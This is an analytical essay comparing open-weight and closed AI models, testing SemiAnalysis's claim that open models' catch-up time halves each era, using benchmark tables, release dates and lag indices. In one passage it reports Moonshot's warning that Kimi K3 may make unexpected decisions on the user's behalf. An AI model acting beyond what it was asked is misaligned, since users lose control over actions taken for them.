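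By the time DeepSeek had closed the gap, closed models had improved again. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and OpenAI o3 in April, and o3 scores about five points higher than R1-0528 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic is missing from this part of SemiAnalysis's account because, according to Cloutier and colleagues, it was focused on turning Claude into the default coding agent and never competed for first place on these benchmarks.

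### Agentic: from Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, passed Opus 4.5 4.8 months after that model's release, scoring 56.3 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 then passed GPT-5.2 6 months after that model's release, scoring 72.4.

Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai gave its coding subscribers access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. Using the later date as the release date lengthens the interval only from 6.0 to 6.1 months.

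The result depends more on which closed model counts as the era's first leader. SemiAnalysis bases its headline figure of 4.8 months on Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on its tests and open models took over a month longer to match GPT-5.2. Kimi K2.6 evidently did not reach GPT-5.2's score, so that score must be between 56.3 and 72.4.

GPT-5.2 also scores higher on other tests. Epoch AI gives it 153.7 points and Opus 4.5 149.9. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, it led on Artificial Analysis’s coding index by 62 to 60.

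#### Checking the two matches

The developers' own figures support the choice of Kimi K2.6 as the first open model to match Opus 4.5. In the table below, the Opus 4.5 scores come from TechInformed, the GPT-5.2 scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), and the scores for both Kimi models from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. A dash means these sources give no score.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) |
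|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3 | – | 50.8 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | – | 55.6 | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| BrowseComp | – | 65.8 | 74.9 | 83.2 |
| Toolathlon (using many software tools) | – | 46.3 | 27.8 | 50.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.0 | 92.4 | 87.6 | 90.5 |

Kimi K2.5 was clearly behind Opus 4.5 on both coding tests in January. Three months later, K2.6 was well ahead of Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 points behind it on SWE-bench Verified. This timing fits Z.ai's account of its own models. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* describes GLM-5, released in February, as only "narrowing the gap" to Opus 4.5.

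On Epoch AI's scores, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched Opus 4.5 on 7 April, less than two weeks before Kimi K2.6 moved ahead. That would make the catch-up time 4.4 months instead of 4.8. This is the best supported of the three headline intervals.

The 6-month figure for GPT-5.2 is less certain. In the table, Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.2 on every benchmark except GPQA Diamond, which is a science exam, not a test of agents. Those results would mean that an open model matched GPT-5.2 in April, after 4.3 months. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averaged ten tests at the time, also supports the earlier date. GPT-5.2 scored 51 on it, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and GLM-5 was only a point behind in February. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 54.

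Epoch AI, however, puts Kimi K2.6 two points below GPT-5.2, in line with SemiAnalysis's result. The developers' figures are also hard to compare closely because each company chose its own settings. Moonshot, for example, ran BrowseComp with a method that discards old material when the model's working memory fills up, which can raise a score a lot. SemiAnalysis also uses newer tests, which developers have had less time to train for. Open models probably matched GPT-5.2 between April and June, and the exact date depends on the tests.

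GLM-5.2 was a large step for Z.ai, which reports a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 81.0, up from 62.0 for GLM-5.1. But closed developers had also improved their models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June GLM-5.2 was the best open model on the revised, nine-test version of Artificial Analysis's index, with 51 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had 56 and GPT-5.5 had 55.

#### Why the era starts with Opus 4.5

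Cloutier and colleagues say Anthropic was the first to get the combination of model and harness right, with Claude Code, but they start the era six months later because of Opus 4.5's reliability.

Reliability matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's mistakes accumulate. If a task takes 20 steps and the model has a 5% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from, it completes the task only 36% of the time. Lowering that chance to 2.5% raises the completion rate to 60%, so a modest improvement at each step can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

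Early users of Opus 4.5 described this kind of improvement. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, one customer reports 50% to 75% fewer errors in using tools and in building and checking code. Another mentions consistent performance through 30-minute coding sessions, and a third customer mentions fewer dead ends in long tasks. Anthropic chose these quotations for its launch page, so they reflect its marketing as much as the model's abilities. The company also cut the price to $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and raised usage limits so that subscribers could use Opus for daily work. The release is a plausible start to an era because the model was reliable and people could afford to run it all day.

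The importance of Opus 4.5 was clearer in hindsight. Kan and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis pointed to a "Claude Code inflection point" on 5 February 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.5 launched and on the day Anthropic released its successor, Opus 4.6.

Cloutier and colleagues did not choose GPT-5.2 as the starting model because they consider its harness, Codex, to have been comparatively crude at the time. They say OpenAI was distracted by side projects such as web browsers. Anthropic's launch page has another example of a harness's effect. On a version of BrowseComp-Plus, Opus 4.5 scored 70.5% by itself and 85.3% with Anthropic's techniques for managing memory, context and teams of subagents.

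This reasoning weakens the 4.8-month figure. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 for qualities that SemiAnalysis's benchmarks don't capture, then declared it matched when an open model beat its score on those benchmarks. By SemiAnalysis's own account, that score understates how good Opus 4.5 was to use, so beating it is a weak test. Kimi K2.6 did so in April, but this doesn't show that K2.6 was as dependable in long tasks.

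SemiAnalysis hints that Kimi K2.6 was not as useful as Opus 4.5, since the open models it credits with doing Anthropic's kind of work are Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If Kimi K3 counts as the first open model to match Opus 4.5, catching up took 8 months, until K3's weights were published on 27 July. That estimate is based on a judgement of usefulness rather than a score, and K3 is much better than Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks, so 8 months is probably too long. A consistent rule would use either benchmark scores or usefulness to choose both the closed starting model and the open model that matches it. With scores, the natural starting model is GPT-5.2 and the catch-up time is about 6 months.

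Starting in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 alongside the general release of Claude Code, would have given a lag of only two months before an open model passed Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index. That figure would be misleading about how long open models took to catch up on agents, because the index includes many tests of knowledge and mathematics, on which Anthropic was not leading anyway. It does show how much the result depends on the choice of starting model.

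### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The same difference between scores and usefulness explains why Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 may outscore it on their composite. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 48 days before Moonshot published K3's weights.

The results in Moonshot AI's model card show roughly where K3's advantage comes from. They cover three of SemiAnalysis's four agentic benchmarks, and the original BrowseComp instead of the fourth, BrowseComp-Plus. The last row and column apply SemiAnalysis's formula to these results, setting the best score in Moonshot's table to 100 for each test.

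| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | K3's lead over Fable 5, in composite points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | −0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | +0.1 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | +0.9 |
| τ³-banking | 33.4 | 26.8 | 33.0 | +4.9 |
| Approximate composite | 98 | 93 | 99 | +5 |

K3 leads by about five points, almost all of them from τ³-banking, which simulates a bank's customer service. Its small gains and losses on the other three tests cancel out. K3's lead on τ³-banking is 6.6 percentage points, or about six of the 97 tasks. Those six tasks become a large lead because scores are scaled by the best result, which is low on this test. Someone who doesn't need a customer-service agent for a bank could fairly call the two models equal.

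GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly higher than K3 in the same calculation, so even if K3 beats Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, it may not have caught up with the best closed model. The calculation is too rough to be sure, because different settings could easily erase a gap of a point or two.

The choice of benchmarks also favors K3, which leads Fable 5 on three of the four in the table. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published at launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis used a wider set of tests and scored K3 at 57 points and Fable 5 at 60.

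Some of Moonshot's comparisons are not quite like for like. It ran K3 on Terminal-Bench in its own harness, Kimi Code, while Fable 5's score comes from the neutral Terminus 2. Fable 5's score also rose from 84.6 in Moonshot's launch post to 88.0 in the later model card. With the older figure, K3's overall lead would be about a point larger. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* warns that the scores it lists from Moonshot and another developer are self-reported and are not a head-to-head test.

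Anthropic's safeguards can lower Fable 5's scores too. When Fable 5 refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the older Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. This happened on 13 of the 80 tasks in Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, some of which concern computer security. Buyers get the same substitutions, so counting them is fair when comparing products, but the resulting scores understate what Fable 5 itself can do. The substitutions probably don't explain why Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on τ³-banking.

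Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable despite the scores, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it, including Claude Code and Claude Tag. They also especially distrust public benchmarks, because developers can train a model in practice environments that closely resemble the test.

Moonshot's own list of K3's weaknesses suggests what such a preference might look like in practice. K3's output can become very unstable if the harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of a session that began with another model. Moonshot also warns that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it faces a minor problem or an unclear instruction. A programmer who uses K3 all day might run into both faults, which a benchmark with a fixed harness and clear instructions would rarely expose.

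### Release dates and finished models

Each interval starts at a closed model's public release, which may come months after training ends. Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that safety testing now delays OpenAI and Anthropic more than it delays Chinese developers, making the agentic catch-up time look too short. They reply that such delays are not new. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Even if Anthropic finished training Mythos, its restricted model from spring 2026, in mid-February, Fable 5 came out only 114 days later.

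The comparison makes it less likely that growing delays explain the short agentic interval, but the evidence is weak. It covers only one model from each period, GPT-4 and Fable 5, and SemiAnalysis does not measure its intervals from either. It measures them from GPT-3.5, o1-preview and Opus 4.5, so the delays for those models are the ones that matter. If the delay for Opus 4.5 were 114 days, for instance, Kimi K2.6 would have come about eight and a half months after Opus 4.5 finished training.

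The table shows SemiAnalysis's sequence with the release dates that reproduce its figures. The opening gap is the closed model's composite score minus that of its first serious open rival. SemiAnalysis's text doesn't give an opening gap for the agentic era.

| Era | Start model | Finishing model | Opening score gap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Llama-3.1-405B, 23 July 2024 | 35.8 points | 19.7 months |
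| Reasoning | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 12.1 points | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (headline) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | – | 4.8 months |
| Agentic (higher-scoring start model) | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | – | 6 months |

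## Whether the catch-up time really halves

SemiAnalysis claims that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era. It measured 19.7 months for the early scaling era, 8.5 for the reasoning era and 4.8 for the agentic era. The second figure is 0.43 times the first, and the third is 0.56 times the second. Exact halving would give 0.50 both times. Cloutier and colleagues call the pattern "remarkably consistent", which is true for the dates they chose. Halving 19.7 twice gives 9.9 and then 4.9 months, close to what they measured.

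But three catch-up times give only two ratios, too few to distinguish halving from other patterns. For example, open developers might need at least three months to copy an advance, however good they get at it. Subtracting three months from each catch-up time leaves 16.7, 5.5 and 1.8 months, each about a third of the one before. So the measurements fit a curve that flattens out at three months as well as they fit halving.

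One can nearly always find a minimum that fits three numbers like these, so this fit isn't evidence that a three-month minimum exists. Whether one exists matters for forecasting, though. In a fourth era, the catch-up time would be 2.4 months if it keeps halving and 3.6 months if it follows the flattening curve. In a fifth, it would be 1.2 or 3.2 months.

### Changing the dates

The ratios also depend on which models one compares. Each row below uses SemiAnalysis's dates except for the change named in the first column. Catch-up times are in months.

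| Change | Early scaling | Reasoning | Agentic | First ratio | Second ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B was the first to match GPT-3.5 | 16.6 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 is the agentic target | 19.7 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| The reasoning era starts with the full o1 | 19.7 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Full o1 and GPT-5.2 together | 19.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.29 | 1.05 |
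| GPT-4o is the early scaling target | 7.5 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 1.13 | 0.56 |

The fall in catch-up time shrinks from 44% to 29% if the agentic target is GPT-5.2, the higher-scoring closed model. With that target, if SemiAnalysis scored the full o1 rather than the preview, open developers took slightly longer to catch up in the agentic era than in the reasoning era.

The last row changes the most, but it isn't a fair replacement for SemiAnalysis's figure, because the claim concerns the first closed leader of each era and GPT-4o was the last of its era. GPT-4o was also little better than GPT-4, so an open developer that had caught up with GPT-4 had little further to go. The row shows how much catch-up times can vary within an era. Open developers took 19.7 months to match one closed model and about 7.5 to match another, a bigger difference than the one between the reasoning and agentic eras.

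RedMonk found a similar spread on individual benchmarks. Open models took 18 months to match GPT-4 on MMLU, and 13 months on both HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They needed at most seven months to match GPT-4o on the same tests, and only two on HumanEval. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, kept its lead for three months on GPQA and one month on SWE-bench Verified.

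RedMonk's figures also fell, but much of the fall came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two models from the same era. This fits poorly with the idea that catch-up times halve whenever a new era starts. It seems more likely that the figures fell because open developers became serious competitors during 2024. Before that, few had tried to train a model as large as GPT-4.

The first of the two falls in catch-up time that SemiAnalysis reports is therefore fairly well supported. Open developers took more than a year to catch up with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 under every plausible choice of dates, and no plausible choice for the reasoning era gives more than 8.5 months. The second fall is much less certain. Depending on the models chosen, benchmark scores give 4.3 to 8.5 months for the reasoning era and 4.3 to 6.1 months for the agentic era, so the second range lies entirely within the first.

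### Counting closed releases instead of months

Catch-up times show no downward trend when they are counted in closed releases instead of months, and changing the dates doesn't alter that. The catch-up times and intervals in the table below come from SemiAnalysis, but SemiAnalysis did not divide the times by the intervals. The last column uses one of the alternative dates from the table above.

| Era | Catch-up time | Average release interval | Releases | With an alternative date |
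|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | 601 days | 213 days | 2.8 | 2.4 (Llama 3 70B) |
| Reasoning | 258 days | 120 days | 2.2 | 1.5 (full o1) |
| Agentic | 147 days | 51 days | 2.9 | 3.7 (GPT-5.2) |

The agentic figure is higher than the reasoning figure in both columns, so this ordering depends less on the choice of dates than the ratios do.

If each closed release is about as big an improvement as it used to be, closed developers have sped up as much as open ones and are as far ahead as before. But if OpenAI and Anthropic now split the same yearly progress into more, smaller releases, 2.9 releases in 2026 represent less progress than 2.8 did in 2023, and open developers have narrowed the gap.

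Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough way to choose between these readings. Llama-3.1-405B was at most about three points behind GPT-4o when Meta released it. R1-0528 was about five points behind o3 at release. Kimi K2.6 was at least four points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, according to scaling01's preliminary scores. Each time open developers matched an era's first leader, a newer closed model was already a few points ahead, and that gap does not appear to be shrinking. The differences are well within the index's margin of error, but they favour the first reading.

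Individual companies may have sped up their releases by less than the drop in the average interval from 213 days to 51. The 51-day average counts OpenAI and Anthropic together, so if each made half the releases, each released a model about every 102 days. In any period when only one company was releasing leading models, the interval would have been longer for that reason alone.

Open developers compare more favourably when catch-up time is measured against the length of each era. The early scaling era lasted 652 days, from ChatGPT to o1-preview, and open models needed 601 of them to match its first leader. The reasoning era lasted 438 days, and open models needed 258. Buyers therefore had an open equivalent for only seven weeks before the early scaling era ended, but for about six months before the reasoning era did. Someone who mainly needs what the first reasoning models could do has benefited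 from that change, even if the best closed model is as far ahead as ever.

### Release delays

The objection that safety testing makes the agentic catch-up time look too short holds only if release delays have grown. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4 and assume 114 days for Mythos.

The GPT-4 figure is sound, though more precise than the public record supports. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of training only to August 2022, so the release on 14 March 2023 came 195 to 225 days later. OpenAI spent that time testing the model, attacking it to find weaknesses and improving it, so some of the delay was ordinary product development rather than time a finished model spent waiting for approval.

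SemiAnalysis's comparison starts with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and that date also helps its case in a way its article doesn't mention. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 while holding back GPT-4, a stronger model it already had.

The 114 days for Mythos run from the assumed end of Claude Mythos Preview's training on 15 February 2026 to the release of a different model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes Fable 5 as a configuration of "a new large language model", which it shares with the restricted Claude Mythos 5. The date that newer model finished training isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how long after training Fable 5 was released.

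The figure makes more sense as a delay in public access to a level of ability. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and Fable 5 as performing almost identically to Mythos 5 in more than 95% of sessions. So Anthropic's staff could use a model of roughly this level 105 days before the public could. For the first 42 days, only the company and its testers had it. For the other 63, Anthropic also gave selected partners access for defensive security work while building stronger safeguards for a general release.

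On some tasks, the delay continued past June. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so its results on hacking tests are close to that model's. Its release barely improved the hacking ability available to the public, although Anthropic's partners had access to a much stronger model.

These dates allow a better test of SemiAnalysis's reply than comparing the two delays alone. For GPT-4 and Fable 5, we can measure how long open developers took to match each model, both from its public release and from when its own developer first had it.

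| Level of ability | In the developer's hands | Public release | Open model at that level | Time from developer's date | Time from public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 23 July 2024 (Llama-3.1-405B) | 23.5 months | 16.3 months |
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 November 2026 at the latest (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 8.3 months | 4.9 months |

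The GPT-4 match uses Epoch AI's scores, while the Fable 5 match uses Artificial Analysis scores reported in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, so the two rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the catch-up time falls by about 70% measured from public release and by about 65% measured from the earlier dates. Longer delays before release therefore can't explain much of the fall.

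So SemiAnalysis is probably right that growing delays didn't create the downward trend, but even a constant delay weakens its claim that the catch-up time halves. Suppose every closed leader had waited 114 days, or 3.7 months, before release. Counted from the end of training, the three catch-up times would be 23.4, 12.2 and 8.5 months, with ratios of 0.52 and 0.70. These ratios are higher than those counted from release because adding 3.7 months to each time increases the shorter ones by a larger proportion.

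scaling01 guesses that American developers' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the gap. If that month applies only to the agentic era, the catch-up time becomes 5.8 months and the second ratio becomes 0.68. However, open developers have also started to delay releases, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

The right starting date depends on the purpose. Customers can't use an unreleased model, so the public date makes sense for them. It also makes sense for measuring how fast rivals copy an advance, since they can't study a model's answers before they have access to it. Measuring how far ahead OpenAI and Anthropic are in research requires the earlier date.

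### Models that may never come out

All of SemiAnalysis's examples are models that eventually reached the public, or whose successors did. By November 2026, this pattern was no longer certain to continue. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release.

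Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis. No released model had done anything comparable, though one proof isn't enough to tell how far ahead the unreleased model is on ordinary work.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic told him it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company announced that it would stop releasing models.

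If they did stop, the measured gap would close whatever progress the companies made internally. The best public closed model would stay where it was, open developers would reach it within months, and every index would show that they had caught up. SemiAnalysis starts timing an era when the era's first closed leader is released to the public, so an era that began inside Anthropic or OpenAI might have no starting date. Open developers would also lose the help they get from studying or copying the newest closed models' answers.

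scaling01 thinks something like this had already happened by July 2026. On this view, Kimi K3 seemed to catch up only because American companies were holding back finished models, and the release of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 would have ended the discussion. The first part is plausible. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, less than seven weeks after Moonshot announced K3, so it may well have existed in some form by then.

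The second part has turned out to be less accurate. The release of a stronger closed model did reopen the gap, but only briefly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Raschka found it level with Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old.

### Extending the trend

The lag between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In June 2026 Dborin fitted a straight line to the data and extended it, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin treated this date as a joke and then explained what was wrong with the extrapolation.

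The index combines several kinds of test, so Dborin repeated the calculation separately for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The average lag across all 18 was almost flat throughout, at just under five months. On the coding index the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the others it had grown moderately. Open models would lead very soon if the coding trend continued, but the average gives no reason to expect a change.

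Even on the main index, the predicted date depends on how one draws the trend line. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the same index in the same month but plotted only the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model. The lag was longest for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and shortest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 2.2 months. It was back up to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the newest of the 23.

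A line drawn from DeepSeek V3's point to GLM-5.2's reaches zero at the end of March 2027, almost four months after Dborin's date. The line starts from the highest point on the chart, which makes the fall look as steep as possible.

scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, because the index can't go above 100. Those curves have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, which has no upper limit, scaling01's lines for the two countries never cross.

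A straight line describes the lag poorly because it eventually falls to zero. To have no lag, an open developer would have to match the best closed model on the day of its release, which it can't do by copying a model that isn't out yet. Copying faster can shorten the lag towards some minimum, but to shorten it further, open developers have to make the advances themselves. Repeated halving at least avoids this problem, because it never brings the lag to zero.

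On 3 December, Raschka measured the lag at 93 days. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, designed to compare models over several years, so this isn't a strict test of Dborin's line. But the choice of index is unlikely to explain a lag of three months rather than zero. Raschka's figure is also shorter than the average of just under five months that Dborin found across the 18 measures.

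The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. Amazon released the weights of a new model, Ergo, on 1 December, two days before the date on Dborin's line, but Ergo scored 323, below K3.1 Pro, so it did not shorten the lag.

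## What other public benchmark indices say about the lag

Several estimates of the lag, including the three months Raschka found in December 2026, don't rely on SemiAnalysis's eras or starting models. Most use an index that combines many benchmarks and covers dozens or hundreds of models. For general ability in 2026, the estimates range from just over one month to about six, mostly because analysts define the lag differently and count different tests.

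### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

SemiAnalysis's composite works only if every model takes the same four tests. Epoch AI's capability index, formally the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doesn't need this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a single number can describe a model's capability, much as an Elo rating describes a chess player's strength. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For a test on which guessing earns nothing, the relationship is an S-shaped curve:

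expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 88% and one at 160 should score 98%. Moving from 130 to 140 adds 38 percentage points, but moving from 150 to 160 adds only ten because the benchmark is close to saturation, so a harder test is needed to separate the best models.

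The researchers find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores they have. They can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models link the tests. By late 2025 they had connected about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point improvement should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues accept that one number oversimplifies a model. They add that a developer can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better at anything else, and no statistical method can fully correct for that.

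### Epoch AI's estimate of four months, or six

To estimate the lag, Epoch AI repeated the same calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. Find the open model with the highest ECI score among those already released.
2. Look back through the models that have held the overall lead, all of them closed in this period.
3. Find the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than that open model.
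4. Count the days since then.

The lag is the average of these daily counts.

Every ECI score is uncertain, so step three needs a definition of "significantly better". Epoch AI uses bootstrap resampling. It draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real set, in which some results may appear several times and others not at all, and refits the whole index. After many repetitions, it can count how often the open model scores higher than a given closed one. It compares the two models within the same refit, so an unusual draw that raises or lowers both scores has little effect on the comparison.

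Epoch AI treats an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the refits. Under this generous rule, the average lag was four months. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

The scores for 1 May 2026 show how much the measured lag depends on the rule. Kimi K2.6 was then the best open model with an ECI score, at 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so the lag under the strict rule was at least 5.4 months. But that two-point gap is small, since the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone spans almost eleven points. If Kimi K2.6 won 5% of refits against every closed leader released before 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out, the lag would be only 2.8 months.

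The score gap suggests that six months is closer than four to what most people mean by a lag. The best closed model was 8 points ahead on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, closed developers need almost seven months to gain 8 points. The four-month figure measures how recent a closed model can be before the data clearly separate it from the best open one.

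#### The earlier three-month estimate

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The average for early 2026 was a month longer, so the lag seems to have grown slightly. Lag and catch-up time are different measures, but if open developers were copying advances twice as fast in each era than in the one before, both should have fallen, and the early 2026 average should have been well below the earlier one.

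That is evidence against a steady halving, though a single month is a small difference, and the 2026 period was short and ended before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3.

Comparing the score gaps from the two studies is less useful, because a point in October was evidently not the same size as a point in May. Epoch AI reported a gap of about 7 points in October and 8 in May. In October it described 7 points as similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, but in the May data those two models are only 2.7 points apart. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress using the ECI, notes that Epoch AI refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points.

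Changes of method can also make open models seem to be catching up quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The later figure of three months is an average that also covers 2023 and 2024, so much of the apparent fall must come from the change in method.

### Raschka's lags on release day

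Artificial Analysis publishes two indices, but only one is suited to comparisons over several years. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of current benchmarks, which the company replaces as they become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond in September because leading models had saturated it, and released a new version of the index in late October. According to the company, that version averages nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Globaia used the Intelligence Index for its chart until November, when it switched to the ECI because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models.

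Artificial Analysis' Progress Index is better suited to long comparisons. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the statistical approach also used for the ECI. Raschka uses this index. For each open model, he counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

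| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release | Closed model released at the start of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

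Raschka names the closed models for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. The other three follow from counting back to the release dates. The closed model in the last column scored at least as high as the open one, and possibly much higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, beat every closed model released before GPT-4o, but on SemiAnalysis's composite it was 9.5 points behind GPT-4o. Looking back to the next closed model above the open one therefore gives a fairly short lag.

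These lags don't decline steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was only a week further behind in July 2024 than Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. But these are only five flagship models, and none came out in the 18 months between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, so they can't establish that the lag stayed level either.

#### Chinese and American open models

The lag also depends on which open models a buyer is willing to use. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, so a buyer that avoids Chinese models faces nearly twice the lag.

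Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed together, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It estimated a shorter lag of three months for open models over much the same period, partly because Meta's Llama models, which are American, were among the best open models in 2023 and 2024. By April 2026, the ten best open models on the Intelligence Index all came from China, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), so the open lag had become largely a measure of Chinese developers' progress.

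### Score gaps on the Intelligence Index

On the Intelligence Index, the gap between the best open and closed models narrowed from 13 points in April 2025 to 6 points a year later. The best open model's score rose from 22 to 54, and the best closed model's rose from 35 to 60.

The gap doesn't shrink smoothly, however. In mid-June 2026, after Artificial Analysis had revised the tests, GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind Claude Fable 5 in the figures yaroslavvb collected. By mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the gap at 3 points, because Moonshot had announced Kimi K3. The score gap on any one date therefore depends partly on which side released a model last.

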